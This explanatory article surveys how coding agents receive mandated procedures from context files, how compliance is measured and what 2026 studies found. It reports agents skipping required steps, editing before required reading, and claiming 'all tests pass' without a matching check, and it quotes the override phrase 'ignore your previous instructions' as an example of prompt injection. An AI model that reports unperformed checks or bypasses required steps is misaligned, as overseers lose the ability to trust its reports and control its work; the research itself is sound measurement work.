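# Compliance with mandated procedures by LLM-based coding agents

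## What is a mandated procedure, and how does it reach a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository by calling tools in a loop until it declares the task done. The tools let it search, read and edit files, and run commands such as a test suite. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Adoption was fast. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15 to 20% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents to some extent, although most of these products only came out in 2025.

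A mandated procedure is a set of steps that a coding agent must carry out, often in a set order, whatever the final result. For example, a team may require the agent to read a design document before it changes anything, run certain checks before it hands the work back, or stop at some point and ask a person. An agent that skips the design document and still writes a correct patch has completed the task but violated the procedure. A rule like "indent with four spaces" is different because it constrains only the finished code, where anyone can check it without knowing how the agent worked.

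Teams mostly write their requirements in a context file, a text file of standing instructions in the repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Take a project with this one:

```
# AGENTS.md
- Read docs/architecture.md and docs/migrations.md before editing any code.
- Run the linter before finishing.
- Ask before changing the database.
```

(A linter is a program that checks source code for style violations and likely mistakes.) Real files have lines similar to the three above. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample file, adapted from the AGENTS.md website, whose workflow section has an instruction to typecheck after a series of code changes. Whether an agent obeys the three lines depends first on whether, when and in what form they reach the model.

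### The agent loop

The model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including building the model's prompt, running its tool calls and managing its memory. Robbes and colleagues describe this process as a loop with four steps. The harness first queries the model with the interactions so far, which initially consist of just the task description. It then parses the response for tool calls and for a sign that the task is over. Next, it runs any tool calls, sometimes after asking the user for permission. If the task is unfinished, it adds the response and the tool results to the earlier interactions and queries the model again.

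Suppose the user types "add a phone number to the customer form". In a compliant run, the model first produces a request to print docs/architecture.md. The harness runs that command and adds the document's text to the prompt. The model then requests docs/migrations.md, and it produces an edit only after both documents are in the prompt. If the new field needs a new database column, the model should stop making tool calls at that point and produce a question for the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reports that a turn in Codex CLI always ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. That message may be a report of finished work or a question, and either one returns control to the user.

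Nothing in this basic loop compares the agent's actions with AGENTS.md. If the model's first output is an edit, the harness makes the edit. If the model produces a closing message without having run the linter, the turn ends. Users can add software checks that block an action, but these are not part of the basic loop. The model chooses which steps to take, and the steps are meant to vary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases, gathering context, taking action and verifying results, that "blend together", and a question about the code may need only the first. A mandated procedure uses only additional text to replace some of the model's discretion with a fixed requirement.

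All of this text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can handle in one query, counting both input and output. Codex CLI resends the whole history with every query, so the prompt grows with each tool result, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. In Claude Code, the window holds the conversation, the contents of opened files, command outputs, CLAUDE.md, notes saved from earlier sessions, loaded skills and the system instructions. Three short lines about procedure share the window with all of this. When the window fills, the harness replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction.

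### Where the context file lands in the prompt

Codex CLI builds its prompt as a list of items, each with a role. The roles, in decreasing order of priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. By Bolin's account, the tool definitions and Codex's base instructions come near the top. A developer message then describes the sandbox (which folders shell commands may write to, and whether they have network access) and when to ask for permission. Another developer message may follow with the user's own configured instructions. The next message, in the user role, gathers "user instructions" from several sources, with the more specific ones later. InfoQ's (2026) summary of the same article places AGENTS.md in this input, not in the system-level instructions. A short message about the working directory and shell follows, and the user's actual request comes last.

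So the three lines reach the model in the same role as the request about the phone number. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report that Codex CLI 0.163.0 adds a heading, "AGENTS.md instructions for" plus the project path, and wraps the content in an INSTRUCTIONS tag. Claude Code 2.1.302 also uses a user message, directly after the system prompt, but its introduction is much more strongly worded and ends "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written."

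Anthropic's documentation for users is much milder. It describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially where instructions are vague or conflict. To put text in the system prompt itself, users have to pass it with a special flag at launch. The capitalized preamble is just more text in the prompt, and how much it adds is unclear. Codex CLI has no such preamble, yet in Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated instruction files, it followed the file even more often than Claude Code did. The two tools ran different models, so the comparison is loose.

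An instruction file may also not be loaded into the prompt. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly only since version 2.1.277, and by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to the example project therefore stops the three lines from loading. For Codex, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a list of fallback file names, such as TEAM_GUIDE.md, and an AGENTS.override.md that overrides the fallback guidance. If an agent appears to have ignored a rule, developers should first check that the rule was in the prompt.

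### Why the role matters

After its first stage of training, a language model continues the text it is given. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, so that it carries out a request instead of just extending it. Developers also train models to handle conflicting instructions from different sources. Under this instruction hierarchy, as Xu and Wu describe it, models learn to follow system and user messages ahead of text that a tool returns. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, gives tool output no authority of its own. The hierarchy is meant to protect against prompt injection, where someone plants a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file.

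This mostly helps the example project, because AGENTS.md arrives among the inputs the model is trained to favour. The training makes the model likely to obey, but does not give it a separate checklist for tracking completed steps.

### Text that the agent has to fetch

The harness loads AGENTS.md but not docs/architecture.md or docs/migrations.md, so the model starts with only the paths to those two files. Their contents enter the prompt, as tool output, only if the model makes a tool call to open them. If docs/migrations.md contains its own procedure, such as "back up the table before every migration", that line has less authority than the line in AGENTS.md that pointed to the file. The agent may well follow it anyway, since agents do act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter, as Xu and Wu note. If a line in AGENTS.md contradicted it, the agent would presumably follow AGENTS.md.

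If a path in CLAUDE.md has an @ sign in front, Claude Code loads that file into the context at launch. The agent then can't skip reading it, but both documents take up context in every session. A path without the @ sign isn't loaded this way. Anthropic explains that when a CLAUDE.md contains only an instruction to read AGENTS.md, the model sees AGENTS.md only if it opens the file. Dos Santos and colleagues present this same arrangement as a way to keep both files in one repository. They also list references to documents that don't explain what the document is for among six common configuration mistakes, and quote a practitioner who found that Claude "will often ignore" a path given without a reason. This evidence is practitioner experience rather than measurement, and it came up in two of the 14 articles they reviewed.

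A procedure kept in a skill, which is a document of instructions for one kind of work, reaches the model in two stages. In Claude Code, the model gets only the skill's short description at the start of a session, and the full text loads when the user invokes the skill or the model selects it as relevant. Anthropic advises users to move any multi-step procedure out of CLAUDE.md and into a skill, and OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex recommends keeping AGENTS.md for durable guidance and turning repeated work into skills. Dos Santos and colleagues examined the context files of 100 popular repositories and flagged 35% of them for holding material that belonged in skills.

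The advice has a sensible basis, since text that a session doesn't need takes up space and may distract the model from text that it does need. But the advice also moves multi-step procedures out of the one file that always loads. If the team puts its database procedure in a skill and the model never invokes that skill, the agent breaks rules that the model never received.

Context files in subdirectories can also arrive too late. Claude Code loads them once the agent reads, writes or edits another file in the same subdirectory. If the agent's first action there is a write, an instruction such as "read the design notes before editing" arrives after the model has produced the edit.

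### Four kinds of requirement

Each of the three lines in the example requires something different from the loop. Together with one more kind of rule, they cover most of what teams ask for.

- **A preparatory step** has to come before the main action. The line about the two documents has a deadline, the first edit, and reading them later does not repair a miss. An edit, command or submission made too soon is a premature action.
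- **An added step** is work that the task would not otherwise need, like the linter run. An agent that has forgotten it can still comply at any time before the closing message. (If it runs the linter and then edits further, the last edits go unchecked, and the wording of the example leaves open whether that counts.)
- **A prohibition** rules something out. In one real file, from the Compass project, the maintainers forbid the use of CSS selectors to locate page elements in tests. An agent keeps a prohibition by doing nothing, so on many tasks it complies without any effort.
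- **A handoff** requires the agent to stop and leave a decision to a person. "Ask before changing the database" is a handoff with a prohibition inside it, because the change must wait for the answer.

A handoff interrupts the agent's loop, because the agent has to pause with the work unfinished. If it runs unattended, as both agents did in Xu and Wu's experiment, nobody is there to reply. The model itself has to raise the question, following the line in AGENTS.md. This differs from the permission prompts that a harness can show before a sensitive command, which depend on the harness's settings. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, for instance, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user.

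*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) sorts real rules in a related way. It breaks the written AI policies of 102 open-source communities into 455 norms, and uses the labels Refuse, Disclose, Verify and Handoff for the policies' provisions. Refuse corresponds roughly to a prohibition, while Disclose and Verify are closer to added steps. No label is specifically for reading before acting, perhaps because contribution policies govern what people submit and contain little about how they prepare. The benchmark built on these policies leaves out provisions that an agent could not reach, such as those that exist only on a project's website.

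### What real context files contain

The broadest survey so far is *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which collected 2,303 context files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 GitHub repositories. The median file has 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex. Depending on the tool, between 59 and 67% of the files changed in more than one commit, and the typical change adds instructions and deletes very little. In a sample of 332 files labelled by hand, testing was the most frequent topic, present in 75.9%. A development process, such as rules for commits and pull requests, appeared in 65.1%, and build and run commands in 63.0%.

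These figures are shares of files, so they don't show how many instructions concern process. A file with a single test command counts the same as one with twenty rules. The Testing label also combines steps, such as "run tests before committing", with advice on how to write a test. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) counts instructions instead. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 distinct versions of context files, an average of 24 per version. Of these, 8,726 were both explicit and actionable, meaning that the file states them directly and they describe something concrete that an agent can do. In a human check of 84 versions, 96.3% of the extracted items were real instructions.

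The table compares the two surveys on the main topics. The last column, calculated here from Voria and colleagues' counts, gives the share of explicit, actionable instructions that their model classified as checkable from the files and commits an agent leaves behind.

| Topic | Share of files (Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues) | Share of explicit, actionable instructions (Voria and colleagues) | Of those, checkable from the results |
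|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 70.8% | 42.8% | 88% |
| Testing | 75.9% | 14.1% | 75% |
| Documentation | 26.8% | 10.9% | 85% |
| Build and run | 63.0% | 8.8% | 25% |
| Development process | 65.1% | 4.3% | 59% |
| Architecture | 68.1% | 1.7% | 86% |

Most context files include some instructions about process, but most of their instructions are about what the code should look like. Build and run, development process and a separate "build" category together make up about 17% of the explicit, actionable instructions, or 31% if everything under testing is included. Neither team counted procedural steps directly, and some must fall under other categories (an instruction to update the documentation after a change, for example), so a procedural share of between a sixth and a third is a rough guess. The guess is also weighted towards Copilot, whose files supplied more than half of the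 instructions in Voria and colleagues' data.

The figure for build and run is low because many of these instructions, though clear, leave nothing behind in the code. The true shares in that column are probably lower still, because the model tended to call an instruction checkable when the human annotator did not. Voria and colleagues' example of an instruction that leaves no trace is "run the linter", which is also the second line of the example file. If the code was clean to begin with, the final files can be identical whether or not the agent ran the linter.

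## How can one tell whether a procedure was followed?

A test suite checks only the final code, which doesn't record the steps an agent took. It therefore can't distinguish between two agents that left identical files, as in the linter example, or show whether an agent read docs/architecture.md before its first edit. Adding more tests doesn't solve this problem.

Tests also miss requirements that show up in the files if nobody wrote a test for them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a patch to Jinja, a Python templating library, that passed 171 functional checks but lacked a required changelog entry. A short script could catch that omission, but violations during the run are harder to detect. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), agents produced working patches in 74.6 to 94.4% of runs but followed only 51.8 to 63.8% of the applicable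 repository policies, and inspecting the patch alone would have missed a large share of the violations.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes through violations nobody should accept in production. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for hidden violations in simulated customer-service tasks. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. This probably sounds worse than it is, because the model is old and one common violation would bother few customers. In 128 of the 140 Claude traces, the agent sent text to the user and made a tool call in the same message.

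An agent can even get a higher outcome score by skipping steps. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested agents on written operating procedures for business tasks. In one warehouse task, a fault in the benchmark made the barcode tool's results differ from the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. With the whole procedure in its prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57%, because it took the barcode result from the input data instead of relying on the tool as the procedure required. When the software released the steps one at a time, the model used the tool as instructed and scored 45%.

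### Three places to look

There are three main ways to check whether an agent followed the required steps. A script can inspect the finished commit. A program can check rules against the trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. A second language model can also read the trace and fill in a checklist. The table applies each method to the example file.

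| Line in AGENTS.md | Script on the commit | Rule on the trace | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read two documents before editing | Cannot tell | Can tell whether and when the agent opened each file | Can also look for signs that the agent used them |
| Run the linter before finishing | Can find remaining lint errors, but not whether the linter ran | Can tell whether it ran, and whether edits came afterwards | Same, but with more room for error |
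| Ask before changing the database | Can find the change, but not the question | Can find the change, but struggles to recognise a question in free text | Can interpret the message |

Commits are easy to collect in bulk. Voria and colleagues linked each agent commit to the version of the context file active at the time, so that they could compare the commit with its instructions. Only 8,600 of their 21,513 commits had context information, and only 6,580 of those also had data on the changed files. The dataset they used identifies agent commits by bot accounts, branch names and co-author lines, which don't show whether a person cleaned up the code before committing it. A script gives the same result every time it checks the same commit, so researchers can estimate its error rate by labelling a sample of commits by hand.

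A trace contains much more than the agent's closing message, and the harness records it independently of the agent, which matters because the closing message may be wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) mentions agents that wrote "all tests pass" without a matching check.

### The ordering rule as a formal check

Take the rule "no edit until the required file has been read". Write the trace as a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and call the required file f. The rule is then:

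```
For every j where aⱼ is an edit,
there is an i < j where aᵢ is a read of f.
```

In temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences, this is "¬edit W read(f)". The W stands for "weak until": no edit may happen until a read of f has happened. It is weak because a run without any edits satisfies the rule even if the agent never opens f. The example project names two documents, so the rule applies once to each. Here are two short traces for the phone-number task:

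| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read docs/architecture.md | read docs/architecture.md |
| 2 | read docs/migrations.md | edit customer_form.py |
| 3 | edit customer_form.py | read docs/migrations.md |
| 4 | run the linter | edit customer_form.py |
| 5 | finish | run the linter |
| 6 | | finish |

Run A satisfies the rule for both documents. Run B satisfies it for docs/architecture.md but violates it for docs/migrations.md, because it first reads that file at step 3, after the edit at step 2. Yet both runs opened the same files, ran the linter and may well have ended with the same patch.

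*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) presents ProcGrep, a library for searching coding traces. An example scoring scheme gives an agent credit for making at least two searches or file reads before its first edit. An agent could earn this credit by opening two irrelevant files, so a check for a mandated procedure must also match the file name.

Whether a run passes also depends on the operator used in the rule. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, define a small language of trace rules and apply it to written manuals for work such as buying hardware. Its basic rules require or forbid a tool call with given arguments, and four operators add order. With "after(edit, read)", every edit needs an earlier read, but a run without edits passes automatically. The operator "follows(edit, read)" requires both calls to occur, with the read first, but under the logical formula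 given for such a rule, one correctly ordered pair is enough. Run B would pass, since the read at step 3 comes before the edit at step 4. To catch the premature edit and also fail runs without edits, an evaluator would need "after" plus a separate rule that requires an edit.

Some procedures allow more than one route. In *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a customer can prove their identity with either a password or a social security number, so a compliance check has to accept either. *AgentOrca* represents the required verifications as a graph and tests whether each main action comes after all of its prerequisites. It also compares the final database with the correct one, but that comparison alone would miss an agent that guessed correctly that a customer was eligible without checking.

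A trace rule is only as accurate as its definitions of "read" and "edit". A coding agent can read or change a file with a dedicated tool, a shell command, or a script. A rule that recognises only the dedicated read tool fails some compliant runs, and one that recognises only the dedicated edit tool misses premature edits made through the shell. A document that Claude Code loads at launch through an @ sign produces no read call, and a read that returns "file not found" shouldn't count. Comparing the program's verdicts with a careful human reading of some traces can reveal such errors.

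### Who checks the rules?

A person or a model also has to translate the written procedure into rules, and can make mistakes. To address this, MANTRA has a language model (GPT-5.4) translate the same passage twice, separately: once into the list of checks, and once into a "world model", which specifies what must be true before each tool call and what the call changes. For example, the hardware manual allows a purchase order only if the item is out of stock and the agent has already consulted an older ordering portal.

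A program converts the checks and the world model into logical formulas, and Z3, an automatic solver, searches for traces on which they disagree. It first looks for a trace that passes every check but violates the world model, which suggests that a check is missing or the world model is too strict. Later it looks for a trace that the world model allows and only one check rejects, which suggests that the check is too strict. A language model proposes repairs and the search starts again, for up to five rounds in the reported experiment.

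The final benchmark includes only 285 of the 703 generated tasks. Anand and colleagues inspected every automatically validated task and removed a few with faults, such as a check that required an exact string. They found no case where the model had made the same mistake in both translations, which is reassuring because one model wrote both. But the two translations can still agree while omitting something in the manual, and the solver considered only traces of up to 16 calls, far fewer than a coding agent may make in one turn. None of the six domains involves coding. Once the checks exist, grading a run requires no language model, so the same trace always gets the same grade.

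### How reliable is a model judge?

A model judge is useful where a simple rule can't capture the requirement, such as whether a message really asked for permission. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to mark coding agents' traces against checklists averaging 32.7 yes-or-no items, and averaged the judges' scores. The judges agreed fairly well. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of items passed ranged from 85.0% to 86.9% depending on the judge, and the share of perfect runs from 25.9% to 31.3%. No model's rank differed by more than one place between judges.

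Ding and colleagues conclude that the judging is reliable. The stable rankings support comparisons between models, but they don't show that the absolute scores are right, since three judges can make the same mistake. The pipeline also shortens very long tool outputs and messages before judging, which may remove evidence from all three judges' input.

Two annotators audited a sample of the checklist items, but not the verdicts, and found that over 95% of the items were clear, based on evidence and answerable with yes or no. The faulty items clustered in the rules for tools and skills, where multi-step workflows made it easier to merge several requirements into one or to define a condition too loosely. So the checklists were weakest on the requirements most relevant to whether an agent followed a procedure.

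Model judges did much worse in Oderinwale's tests. Six models answered structured queries about coding traces, such as how many files an agent had read, whether one action followed another, or whether an action was missing. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 score of 0.278, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.152. (F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, and its maximum is 1.) ProcGrep scored 1.000 because its own matches served as the answer key. A judge that understood "read" differently from ProcGrep was marked wrong, so the low scores may partly reflect unclear definitions. Still, there is little reason to use a model judge to count actions or check their order when a program can do both exactly, in about a microsecond per decision.

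### From single items to whole runs

Ding and colleagues define two scores, which correspond to per-item and all-items compliance. Suppose there are N runs, and that in run i the agent passes pᵢ of Kᵢ applicable items.

```
Per-item compliance (CSR)  = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ / Kᵢ)
All-items compliance (ISR) = (number of runs with pᵢ = Kᵢ) / N
```

A check item is applicable only if something in the run triggers it, so a rule about commit messages doesn't count when the agent makes no commit. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 30 applicable items in one run and 20 of 40 in another. Its check item success rate (CSR) is the average of 100% and 50%, which is 75%. Pooling the items would give 50 out of 70, or 71%. CSR weights every run equally, so a single item matters more in a run with few applicable items. The agent's instance success rate (ISR) is 50%, because it passed every applicable item in one of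 the two runs.

The best model in the OctoBench tests, Claude Opus 4.5, had a CSR of 85.6% and an ISR of 28.1%. The second number looks terrible next to the first, but it is actually much higher than one might expect. If a run had 33 items and the agent passed each one independently with a probability of 0.856, the chance of a perfect run would be

```
0.856³³ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%.
```

The observed share is nearly fifty times as high, which suggests that failures cluster in some runs and are absent from others. The two scores also imply that the imperfect runs passed about 80% of their items on average, since (85.6 − 28.1) / 71.9 ≈ 0.80. With 33 items, that is an average of six or seven failures per imperfect run.

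One likely cause is that a single omission breaks several items. An agent that never invokes a required skill fails the item about invoking it and probably also the items about following its workflow. Another is that some tasks are easier than others. Differences in difficulty between items on the same checklist can't be the explanation, because if items are independent and their average pass rate is fixed, unequal pass rates make a perfect run less likely.

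Part of the gap arises because 33 is the average length of the full checklist, while the number of applicable items varies from run to run and is often smaller. With 20 applicable items, independence would predict 4.5% perfect runs. To reach 28%, a typical run would have to have only about eight applicable items, which seems unlikely given how long the checklists are. Clustering therefore probably accounts for most of the gap, but this calculation can't give an exact share.

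Judge errors affect the two scores very differently. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the items that an agent has satisfied, CSR falls by at most about one percentage point. But a fully compliant run with 33 items has only a 72% chance of a perfect mark (0.99³³), assuming independent errors. Errors in the agent's favour raise ISR instead.

ISR also depends on the length of the checklist, so it isn't comparable across benchmarks. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* judges each run against one focal rule, which makes the two scores identical. Neither score accounts for how serious a failure is, so an unapproved database change and a forbidden emoji each count as one failed item.

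### Did the correct answer come from the procedure?

CSR and ISR measure compliance separately from whether the agent solved the task. Schabert and Peters combine the two. For each run, they compare the set C of tools the agent called with the set E of tools the procedure was expected to use.

```
Coverage              = |C ∩ E| / |E|
Process adherence     = share of runs with coverage ≥ 0.5
Grounded success rate = (runs with a correct answer and coverage ≥ 0.5) / (all runs)
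```

With the full procedure in its prompt, Kimi K2.5 reached the coverage threshold in 94.5% of runs and answered correctly in 90.4% of those, for a grounded success rate of about 85.5%. Another 2.3% of runs were correct but below the threshold. Such runs were rare overall, but they produced 34 of the model's 71 correct answers in the tasks about verifying business customers. Schabert and Peters describe these answers as produced without any of the prescribed verification tools, but falling below the threshold only means that the agent called fewer than half of the expected ones.

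Coverage ignores order, arguments and whether the agent used what the tools returned. If the expected tools are "read", "edit" and "run the linter", both runs in the trace table score 100%. How much these gaps matter depends on how agents fail. In the tests by Anand and colleagues, 76% of 10,895 failed checks involved a missing call that was either required itself or needed by an ordering rule. Coverage can detect many of these omissions, but it can't detect that an agent did the required reading only after editing.

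The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, and it can change the conclusion. Under it, releasing the steps one at a time raised adherence for all four models. But when Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, releasing the steps this way lowered adherence from 87 to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

The expected set of tools is uncertain. The benchmark does not list the required tools for each task, so for two branching procedures Schabert and Peters inferred the set from what most correct runs had done. When they tried to build a stricter measure, which delivery method came out better depended on whose runs they used to infer the list. A team that names its required files in AGENTS.md avoids this problem because the list exists before any agent runs.

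### An opened file may go unused

Even a perfect ordering check shows only that the agent opened the file before editing. The agent may have printed just the first twenty lines, or context compaction may have removed the relevant passage before the edit. The model may also have had the whole document in its prompt and made the same edit it would have made without it.

One way to test whether an agent used a document such as docs/migrations.md is to include something the agent couldn't guess, such as an odd naming rule for new migrations, and then look for it in the patch. The rule must not appear anywhere else in the repository, or the agent could copy it from existing code. This test works only for documents that have a recognizable effect on the code. A document that explains why the system has its current structure may improve an agent's decisions without adding any phrase or name to the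 patch that one could search for.

An experimenter can make scoring easy and exact by requiring a marker, such as a fixed comment above every new function, and counting the markers with a script. This works well for testing whether a line in the context file affects the output at all, but it is a much weaker stand-in for a real procedure. Adding the marker takes one line of text and no extra tool calls, and the agent can do it at any time before finishing. Reading two long documents before starting work takes several calls and delays the first edit, so an agent that adds the comment every time may still skip the reading.

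## How often do agents follow the instructions they are given?

Coding agents seem to follow most individual instructions, but they seldom finish a task without breaking at least one. Measured compliance rates range from below 1% to above 85% because researchers have counted different things on different kinds of work. Almost all the relevant results date from 2026. According to Voria and colleagues, the earlier AgentIF (2025) tested models on long system prompts with many constraints, but only within a single interaction.

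### Built coding tasks

OctoBench, from January 2026, has 217 tasks in 34 software environments. Ding and colleagues used three harnesses: Claude Code 2.0.69, Kilo 0.10.2 (an open-source agent usually run in the VS Code editor) and Droid 0.42.2 (made by Factory.ai). Eight models attempted each task three times. Each task has one main source of instructions: the system prompt in 55 tasks, a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file in 60, a skill in 46, saved notes from earlier work in 29, and a long user request in 27.

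To write the checklists, Ding and colleagues ran a GPT-5.1 agent 16 times on each task and had GPT-5.1 list the requirements that appeared in the traces. The 7,098 items therefore include rules that users never see, such as the harness's tool definitions and the reminders it inserts during a session. About four-fifths of the items concern formats, styles and policies. Most of the rest concern the work itself, such as whether the agent implemented the requested change, so an ordinary bug can also prevent a run from getting a perfect score.

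| Model | Per-item compliance | All-items compliance | All-items, Claude Code | All-items, Kilo | All-items, Droid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% | 28.4% | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% | 16.7% | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 13.0% | 14.4% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
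| ChatGLM 4.6 | 80.4% | 12.7% | 13.9% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 80.3% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

The eight models scored on OctoBench are within six points of each other on per-item compliance, but the best had nearly three times as many perfect runs as the worst. All eight came out in 2025, and there appear to be no published OctoBench scores for newer models.

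Violations of AGENTS.md were not the main reason runs fell short of full compliance. Under Kilo and Droid, models satisfied every item in that file in 64 to 98% of runs, depending on the model and the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 92% of runs under Kilo and 98% under Droid. But it satisfied every system-prompt item in only 37% and 67% of runs, respectively, and every item about tool definitions in 54% and 63%. System-prompt rules cover things like the language and length of the reply, a ban on emoji, or the order in which to use tools. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a source with few items is easier to satisfy completely, and Ding and colleagues don't report how many items each source contributed. Still, the best model's 28% rate of full compliance doesn't mean that it ignored AGENTS.md in the other 72% of runs.

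### Does the harness matter?

Ding and colleagues conclude that changing the harness is a major source of variation for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a perfect run 16.7% of the time under Claude Code and only 4.4% of the time under Kilo. However, the three harnesses don't seem to have run the same tasks. If they had each run all 217, a model's overall score would be the plain average of its three harness scores. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average of the three all-items scores is 29.5%, which is close to the reported 28.1%, but the average of the per-item scores is 89.4%, well above the reported 85.6%. One can solve for the weights that fit both of its overall scores:

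```
Per-item:   84.39a + 89.26b + 94.60c = 85.64
All-items:  28.39a + 20.00b + 40.17c = 28.11
            a + b + c = 1

a ≈ 0.81 (Claude Code), b ≈ 0.12 (Kilo), c ≈ 0.06 (Droid)
```

The weights calculated from MiniMax M2.1's scores are almost the same. If these weights are right, Droid would have run about 14 of the 217 tasks and Kilo about 27. With so few tasks, a handful of hard ones could change a score by many points.

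A difference in tasks would also explain why all eight models had higher per-item compliance under Droid than under Claude Code, yet seven of the eight had fewer perfect runs under Droid. The tasks about skills, on which agents tend to fail many items at once, seem to exist only under Claude Code. They would lower its per-item average a lot without affecting the perfect runs on its other tasks. The harness may still have a real effect, since it decides what text reaches the model and in what form. Measuring that effect would require running the same tasks under all three harnesses.

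### Real commits

Benchmark tasks are artificial, so Voria and colleagues looked at what agents had done in real projects. They linked 621 versions of context files to 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 repositories. Their model classified 6,552 of the instructions in those files as explicit, actionable and checkable from the files and commits. Each needed its own script, since instructions on the same topic can differ, as when one naming rule requires camelCase for methods and another snake_case for file names.

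The scripts came about in four steps:

1. For each instruction, a language model described what compliance would look like in a commit, for example that every method name added or changed is in camelCase.
2. From that description, a coding model (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct) wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test pairs. Each pair consisted of one invented commit that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it.
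3. Every script ran on every pair. Voria and colleagues accepted a script only if it handled at least two pairs correctly and at least one other script agreed with it on a large share (60%) of the pairs it passed.
4. The accepted script ran on the real commits that touched a relevant type of file. It received the changed files before and after the commit, the commit message and the branch name, and returned a yes or a no.

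This process yielded 4,123 scripts. About half of them had no relevant commits to check, which left 2,053 instructions and 18,594 checks. Voria and colleagues then calculated the share of relevant commits that complied with each instruction. The mean was 59.8% and the median was 100%. Agents followed 1,116 instructions (54.4%) in every relevant commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in some but not all.

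| Group | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By agent** | | | |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0% | 100% |
| Claude Code | 799 | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 117 | 51.2% | 100% |
| **By category (those with at least 40 instructions)** | | | |
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
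| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

The medians look strange because agents followed most instructions either nearly always or almost never. Codex has a median compliance rate of 100% and a mean of 51.2%, which is possible if it always followed slightly more than half of the instructions and almost never followed the rest.

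Only two of the differences in the table remained when Voria and colleagues restricted the analysis to instructions with at least three, and then at least five, relevant commits. Copilot complied more than Claude Code, and agents followed implementation details more often than testing instructions. Both effects are small. The agents also worked in different repositories with different mixes of instructions, so Copilot may have complied more because its instructions were easier. Development process had the lowest mean in the table, but only 14 of its 50 instructions met the first cutoff and 7 met the second, too few to establish a difference from other categories.

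### Always or never?

Voria and colleagues interpret the split as a sign that a context file works like a switch: an agent either takes up an instruction or ignores it. Thin evidence accounts for some of the pattern. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and 540 had just one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But the split remains among instructions with at least five relevant commits, where 86.2% are still at one extreme or the other. If each commit had an independent 60% chance of complying with each instruction, that share would be at most

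```
0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.
```

Commits under the same instruction do come out alike, but this may be due to faulty scripts rather than the agent. Voria and colleagues read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 27 (29%) did not implement the instruction correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example from the context file as a literal requirement. For example, if a file contains the line "name each test file after its module, e.g. test_orders.py", a script with this fault would look for test_orders.py in every commit. It might reject all of them, even if the agent named every test file correctly. An instruction that the agent always followed would then count as one it never followed. If the same error rate applies to the 2,053 instructions, nearly 600 of them had a faulty script, a large number compared with the 766 in the "never" group.

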